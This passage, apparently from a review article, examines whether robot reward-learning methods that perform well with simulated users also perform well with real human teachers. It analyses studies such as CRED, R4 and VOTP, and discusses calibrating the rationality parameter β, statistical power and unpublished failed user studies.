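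The window result comes from only five volunteers, and Cao and colleagues do not report how often this kind of comparison occurred. The result shows that human judgement can differ from the built-in reward, but not how much the two differ across a whole set of answers.

### Fitting a simulator to people

Even a small human study can improve the next simulation, most simply by replacing an arbitrary β with a measured one. Suppose a participant with an assigned goal chooses the better path in 15 out of 20 comparisons, each with a reward difference of 1. The best estimate of β is ln(15/5), or about 1.1. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, so 20 answers can do little more than distinguish a careful person from someone who is guessing.

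Pooling people's answers gives a more precise average but can hide the differences between people. If six participants have a β of 3 and six have a β of 0.2, they will choose the better path 75% of the time overall. A simulator that gives every user a β of 1.1 would match this average but would not resemble any of the twelve participants. It is better to give each simulated user a value drawn from the observed range, and to fit separate values for demonstrations and comparisons.

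Researchers can also measure a particular kind of error and add it to the simulation to see how much of the difference in performance it explains. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that people mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons of arcade-game clips. When the researchers gave simulated users similar error rates, performance barely changed in most games but fell significantly in one, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Mislabelling therefore explained only part of why learning from people had worked less well than learning from simulated users.

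The same approach works for systematic departures. A team could test its method on one group of simulated users who add up rewards and another who judge by regret, or give some users a preference for smooth motion that the learning method has no feature for. Where possible, the team should use human data to set the sizes of these effects. It can then check the simulator by fitting it to some participants' answers and measuring how well it predicts those of others, using the same kind of loss as Knox and colleagues.

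A simulator fitted to a dozen students may be inaccurate for other people. The students' β reflects how well they understood the instructions, how familiar they were with the controls, how tired they were and how difficult the questions were. The seven people in the study by Ghosal and colleagues were close to optimal in comparisons but struggled with demonstrations, so even one person's β can change with the type of feedback. Older users or people with paralysis may make different errors, and a simulator cannot produce an error that nobody in the original group made. Generating 1,000 simulated users from the twelve students would add no information about these groups.

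The remedy is to repeat the calibration with the people who will use the robot. Answering 20 calibration questions would take each person about 15 minutes at the pace of the participants with paralysis in Shankar and colleagues' study. If several people take part, 20 questions each is enough to reveal a large difference from the students.

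## Do methods that win with simulated users also win with real ones?

Methods that win with simulated users usually also win with real ones, in the few papers that tested the same method on both. None of the papers below reports a method that lost in simulation but won with people. But in one study, a competing method that had performed about as well in simulation did worse when people answered the questions, and in others the researchers never tested the strongest competing methods with people. The simulated and human experiments also tend to differ in many ways besides the users, so it is hard to say what caused a change in the results.

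### Designing the scene as well as the question

The fullest comparison is the one by Tung and colleagues, who tested CRED on ten simulated users and then on 25 people. CRED keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the person's possible weights, and updates it after each answer. To choose the next question, it works through four steps:

1. It samples many weight vectors from the belief and keeps a few that point in very different directions.
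2. It plans the best path for each of these vectors, as if that vector were the truth.
3. It calculates how informative a comparison between each pair of paths would be, and keeps the best pair.
4. It repeats this in other imagined scenes and asks about the best pair from the most informative scene.

The measure of informativeness is information gain:

information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

H is the entropy of the belief, which is larger when the belief is more spread out. E is an average over the possible answers, weighted by their probability. The gain is therefore the uncertainty that an answer should remove.

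Some scenes can't separate two hypotheses about what a person cares about. If the laptop sits in a far corner of the table, someone who cares about it and someone who doesn't have the same best path, so comparing their paths gives no information. Placing the laptop across the direct route makes the paths differ, and a single answer is then very informative. In the delivery task, CRED instead changes the surfaces of streets on the shortest route. There are too many layouts to try them all, so an optimiser uses the scenes already tried to pick promising new ones.

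Tung and colleagues compared CRED with two older approaches. One generates routes at random and picks the most informative pair for the user to compare, and the other plans with the average of the current belief and adds some random exploration. The researchers also built versions of both that use randomly altered scenes.

With simulated users, CRED's average correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.979 on the tabletop and 0.906 in navigation. It reached 0.998 in a third task, a moon-landing game that was not part of the user study. The average-belief method levelled off at about 0.6 and stopped finding informative questions after roughly eight questions.

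The 25 participants then used CRED, the random-route method with random scenes, and the average-belief method. All figures in the table are medians.

| Measure | CRED | Random routes in random scenes | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Easy to choose (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

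CRED was significantly better in every comparison except one, its tabletop accuracy against random routes.

### Why the two sets of numbers can't be subtracted

The simulated figures are means and the human ones are medians, so it isn't safe to read 0.979 and 0.97 as perfect transfer to people, or 0.906 and 0.78 as a loss of 0.13. A median doesn't reflect how badly the worst cases went. If 22 of 25 participants scored 0.97 and three scored 0, the median would be 0.97 but the mean would be 0.85.

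Participants also answered fewer questions than the simulated users, only six per task with each method. In simulation, CRED needed about ten questions to pass 0.95 on the tabletop and about 16 to converge in navigation. The human navigation score therefore comes from less than half as many answers, and might have matched the simulated result if participants had answered more.

In the tabletop task, people did about as well after six answers as the simulated users did at the end, which is surprising if people answer more noisily. The most likely reason is that the participants were teaching easier preferences. They were all assigned the same weights, dominated by electronics, while the ten simulated users had deliberately varied preferences. One strong preference probably takes fewer questions to learn than a balance of several.

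The team could remove most of these differences without recruiting anyone by rerunning the simulation with six questions and the assigned weights, and reporting medians. Any remaining gap would be much better evidence about people.

### What the participants changed

In simulated navigation, CRED beat every randomised-scene variant except the random-route method. With human participants, that method scored 0.57 and CRED scored 0.78. Tung and colleagues point out that the random routes don't have to reach the destination. This makes their features more varied, but a route that wanders off is harder for a person to judge.

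The ease ratings fit this explanation but don't prove it. The drop may also have occurred because random routes need more than six questions to do well, or because they suit the assigned weights badly. If random routes still did about as well as CRED after six simulated answers in the matched simulation, the participants would be the likely cause of the drop.

On the tabletop task, the gap between the same two methods was 0.22, about the same as in navigation, but it was not significant. A few participants may be responsible. The team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks participants by the size of the difference between their two scores and then adds up the ranks of those who went against the trend. With 25 people, a total above 89 is not significant, even before any correction for multiple tests. If the four people with the largest differences went against the trend, their ranks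 alone would total 94 (25 + 24 + 23 + 22). Tung and colleagues saw a few outliers with both methods. The result leaves open whether CRED's advantage holds for nearly everyone or fails badly for a few, and it doesn't show that random routes are just as accurate on a tabletop.

The user study also can't show which part of CRED helped. In simulation, removing either the scene design or the planning of paths from sampled weights reduced accuracy or slowed learning. Participants didn't try either of these reduced versions, so the evidence that scene design helps on its own comes entirely from simulation. Ngui and colleagues haven't tested their environment edits with people either.

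### Difficulty that a simulation can predict

Simulated users sometimes do reflect how hard a question is. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) compared information gain with volume removal, an older rule that picks questions expected to rule out as many candidate weights as possible. Volume removal is flawed because it can rate showing the same motion twice as an ideal question.

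In 100 simulated runs per task, information gain learned faster in all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. The researchers then gave people 15 questions from each method in random order, without saying which was which. Fifteen people did a driving task and a throwing task on a screen, and twelve worked with a physical arm. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two screen tasks, they also preferred the final motion from the information-gain reward.

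The simulation worked here because two motions with almost equal rewards are hard to tell apart for a Boltzmann-rational program and usually for a person too. The program's choice rule includes no other source of difficulty, so the simulation cannot predict the trouble people have with a route that never reaches its destination.

A second study in the same paper revealed a drawback that the simulations left out, which was the time users spent waiting for questions. Fifteen people taught the arm once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. They preferred the mixed method and thought the resulting robot did the task better. But they did not find it significantly easier (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard for the demonstrations. Several complained about the wait. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate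 each question, or about 11 minutes over the session. Benchmarks with simulated users that count only the number of questions leave out this delay, so a slow method can score as well as a fast one.

### One set of ratings, two algorithms

Kharyal and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having eight participants rate a fixed set of clips and training both algorithms on the same ratings. Because participants didn't try the two methods separately, neither order effects nor enthusiasm for the new method can explain the result.

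The new algorithm, R4, takes one clip from each rating category and ranks the clips by predicted reward. It then penalises the mean squared difference between the clips' ranks and their ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The older algorithm gives each category a band of predicted scores and pushes every clip towards the middle of its band.

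R4 had beaten the older algorithm in simulation, and it did so again with people:

| Task | People | R4 | Older algorithm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopping forward | 6 | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

The scores are built-in reward, and higher is better. People had used from 4 to 12 categories, and used them very unevenly. There was some sign in the simulations that this would matter, since the older algorithm got worse with the wrong number of categories, while R4 stayed stable.

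On the reaching task, R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the human ratings. They may be right, but performance was measured by the task's built-in reward, so the gap could also arise if the raters preferred different behavior from what that reward favors.

Two details slightly weaken the comparison. The researchers had not compared the two algorithms on hopping in simulation, so only the reaching task was tested with both simulated and real users. The published statistics for that task are consistent with a test on five scores per method, although seven people took part. Each person's ratings were used for five training runs, so the test may have used one average per run instead of one per person. The difference is large enough that it would probably still be significant in a test that compared participants.

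Muslimani and Taylor also found that their method won with both simulated and human teachers. The method first trains a reward model to give random behavior the lowest reward. With programs as teachers, adding this step to four existing algorithms in nine simulated tasks significantly improved performance in 23 of 36 cases and never significantly reduced it. With human teachers, the method beat one of those algorithms in both tasks tested, on either final performance or performance over the whole of training. One of these tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart, had also been tested with programs as teachers, and the method did about as well with people.

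### Ten labels from people or from a program

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a method called VOTP that needs only about ten comparisons. VOTP uses a model trained on videos of everyday human activities to represent each clip as a list of numbers. It then matches unlabelled clips to similar labelled ones and copies the preferences across, which turns ten answers into thousands of preference labels. A robot then learns from recorded behaviour, using the resulting reward.

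The researchers ran VOTP on seven datasets, once with labels from a scripted teacher and once with labels from people. The human labels for the walking and hopping robots came from an earlier project, and those for the arm tasks came from four people with no robotics background. The last column below shows a separate check from the same paper, with every reward set to zero. The robot can still score well without a reward because the training keeps it close to the recorded behaviour.

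| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, half expert data | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walking, data from a learner | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walking, half expert data | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
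| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

On average, human labels scored slightly lower than scripted ones, and the whole difference came from the two datasets with a walking robot. On the other five, human labels did as well as scripted ones. On the walking dataset with expert data, human labels scored 17 points lower than scripted labels and 10 points lower than no reward at all. Each figure comes from five training runs, so the 10-point gap could be luck, but there is no sign that human labels helped on this dataset.

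This comparison also doesn't show whether VOTP still beats its rivals with human labels. The main experiments compared it with eight of them, nearly always using scripted labels. With those labels, three rivals scored between 103 and 110 on the expert walking data. Luu and colleagues did not test these rivals with human labels, which might have lowered their scores as much as VOTP's or not at all.

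The one exception is an eighth dataset, which recorded a hopping robot while it learned. Scripted labels didn't work there for any of the rivals, even in large quantities, so the team used human labels for every method. VOTP scored 91.1, the best rival 90.5, and the other seven rivals between 1.3 and 59.4. The top two effectively tied, although the rival took two days to train and VOTP took less than two hours.

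The researchers also tested VOTP on a physical arm with labels from a human teacher, five for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. It succeeded in eight of ten attempts at the banana and seven of ten at the drawer. The same training without the copied preferences succeeded in five of ten at each. Ten attempts are too few to show much, and even the larger difference, eight against five, gives a p-value of about 0.35.

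### A scripted teacher is not always the better teacher

On that eighth dataset, people's labels worked where the scripted teacher's failed, so a program with perfect knowledge of the reward is not always the best teacher, though researchers often assume it is. *SENIOR* (2025), which presents a way of choosing comparisons for simulated arm tasks, describes results from a scripted teacher as an upper limit on performance.

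Metcalf and colleagues ran a much larger study, collecting about 280,000 answers from 2,033 people, enough for 50 people to judge each pair of clips. They used the majority answer for each pair. They then trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, once from these majority answers and once from the answers of an error-free program. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained directly on the built-in reward for the same length of time.

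| Task | Crowd and program agreed, first round | After one round: crowd | After one round: program | After the last round: crowd | After the last round: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

People were better teachers than the simulated user early in training but worse by the end. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd did well early on because it could rate two clips of flailing as equal, while the simulated user always firmly preferred one, however small the difference in reward. Later, when the robot was already close to the target, the crowd could no longer guide it towards finer improvements, and the robot they were teaching to walk ended up running.

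A method that does well early in learning might therefore look better with people than in simulation, and one that is good at refinement might look worse. The study can't show whether this happens, because it used only one learning algorithm. Metcalf and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier tests with people, most of which ran only the new method. Their own crowd was probably more reliable than any single lab volunteer, because a majority vote of 50 cancels out most mistakes.

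Which method wins can also depend on who is teaching. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts the scores people give while watching a robot into comparisons. The version that learns from one person beats older methods when that person gives high-quality feedback. A second version, which pools feedback from several people, is more robust across users. If a method's advantage depends this much on the teacher, a study with eight or ten participants could easily misjudge its average advantage.

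### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A claim like "we validated the method with real users" could mean that the method works with some people, that it outperforms a rival method with people, that its advantage is as large with people as in simulation, or that its model of how people answer is right. Each of these requires quite different evidence.

| Study | Works with some people | Beats a rival with people | Advantage as large as in simulation | Model of people is right |
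|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tung and colleagues | Yes | Yes, except in tabletop accuracy against random routes | No matched test | Not tested |
| Kharyal and colleagues | Yes | Yes, one rival | Unclear, though its own score barely fell | Not tested |
| Muslimani and Taylor | Yes | Yes, one rival | Unclear, though its own score held up on one task | Not tested |
| Luu and colleagues | On most datasets | Tied with the best of eight on one dataset | Not tested | Not tested |
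| Bıyık and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on ease and the final motion | Measures differ | Right about which method's questions are easier |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Yes | No rival | Not tested | Evidence against an error-free program |

The studies support the first claim well. That claim is modest but useful, since a method can fail with people for reasons as basic as an unreadable question. The studies also give fair support to the second claim, usually for comparisons with one or two other methods on a couple of tasks.

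None of these studies establishes that a method's advantage is as large with real users as in simulation. Showing that takes more participants than showing that an advantage exists. Ten participants are enough to detect a paired effect of 1.0, but distinguishing 1.0 from 0.5 takes about 34, even if the simulated figure is exact. A method's own score isn't enough either, because its advantage also depends on the other method's score. R4 lost little when people replaced simulated users, but its lead would still have shrunk if the older algorithm had lost nothing.

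Good performance is also weak evidence that the model of people is right, because a wrong model can still lead to roughly the right reward. Kharyal and colleagues show that R4 can recover the correct order of clips under many kinds of noise, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average, so R4's success is little evidence of how people rate. CRED assumes the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, and a high correlation after six answers doesn't confirm that participants followed it. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best β depends on the type of feedback, which is a reason to doubt any single default.

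Testing the model requires looking at people's answers. The 25 participants in the CRED study made 900 choices, which the researchers could use to check whether mistakes became more common as the two paths got closer in assigned reward, as the Boltzmann rule predicts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also provide indirect evidence. Their regret training led to better learned rewards, which suggests that untrained people had been departing from the regret rule in ways that made the learned rewards worse.

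### What disappears between simulation and the user study

Researchers rarely test every method from their simulations with real people. Tung and colleagues dropped the average-belief method with random scenes because it had done about as well in simulation as the version without random scenes. Muslimani and Taylor kept only one of four existing algorithms because all four had performed similarly in simulation. Kharyal and colleagues compared their method with four other methods in their largest set of simulations, but three of those learn from comparisons, and their human participants gave only ratings.

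Each choice saves participants time, but the first two rely on simulation to predict which competing methods matter with people, which is partly what the user study should test. Participants in the CRED study rated the average-belief method slightly easier than random routes. With random scenes, it might have combined readable paths with new information. It might also have done no better than without them, as in simulation, but the study can't show which.

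Studies with real users also tend to use easier tasks. *PB²* (2025) reports that a common set of simulated arm tasks often requires 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons before a method performs well, and calls this unrealistic for people. At the pace of the participants with paralysis in Shankar and colleagues' study, 2,000 comparisons would take about 24 hours. Researchers therefore pick tasks that a person can teach in one sitting, as Muslimani and Taylor did. A method that helps mainly on hard tasks may then show little advantage with people, and one that fails on hard tasks will look fine.

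Sometimes a feature meant to accommodate people is tested only with simulated users. R4's rating categories can change during training as people's standards shift, but the researchers tested this only with simulated ratings, because their participants rated a fixed set of recorded clips. Bıyık and colleagues ran five sets of experiments, but only the one comparing rules for choosing questions used both simulated and real users. They tested the order of demonstrations and comparisons, and the rule for when to stop asking, only with simulated users.

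Parts of the simulated teacher can also leak into the human stage.

The selection of whole methods is harder to notice. A method that loses in simulation rarely gets a user study, so nobody learns whether people would have liked it or taught it well. If 80% of the methods that win in simulation also win with people, but 80% of the losers would have too, then winning in simulation doesn't predict winning with people.

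Failed user studies may also go unpublished. Suppose 40 methods win in simulation and 20 of them are also better with people. If every team runs a user study with 80% power, about 16 of those 20 will get a significant result, and one of the other 20 might get one by chance. If the remaining teams publish only their simulations, readers will see 16 or 17 successes and no failures, although half the methods did not transfer. It is hard to know how often this happens because abandoned studies are not reported. Roughly half the papers in Muslimani and Taylor's review tested only their own authors, and any of these could have left out a failed user study.

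Some of these gaps are easy to close. When people label a fixed set of clips, researchers can run every rival method on the same labels without collecting more. Luu and colleagues could do this with the human labels they already have, and Kharyal and colleagues have released their ratings for others to use. It is harder for methods such as CRED, which choose each question based on the last answer, because a rival method would have asked different questions. For those methods, researchers can only find out how a dropped rival performs with people by running new sessions.
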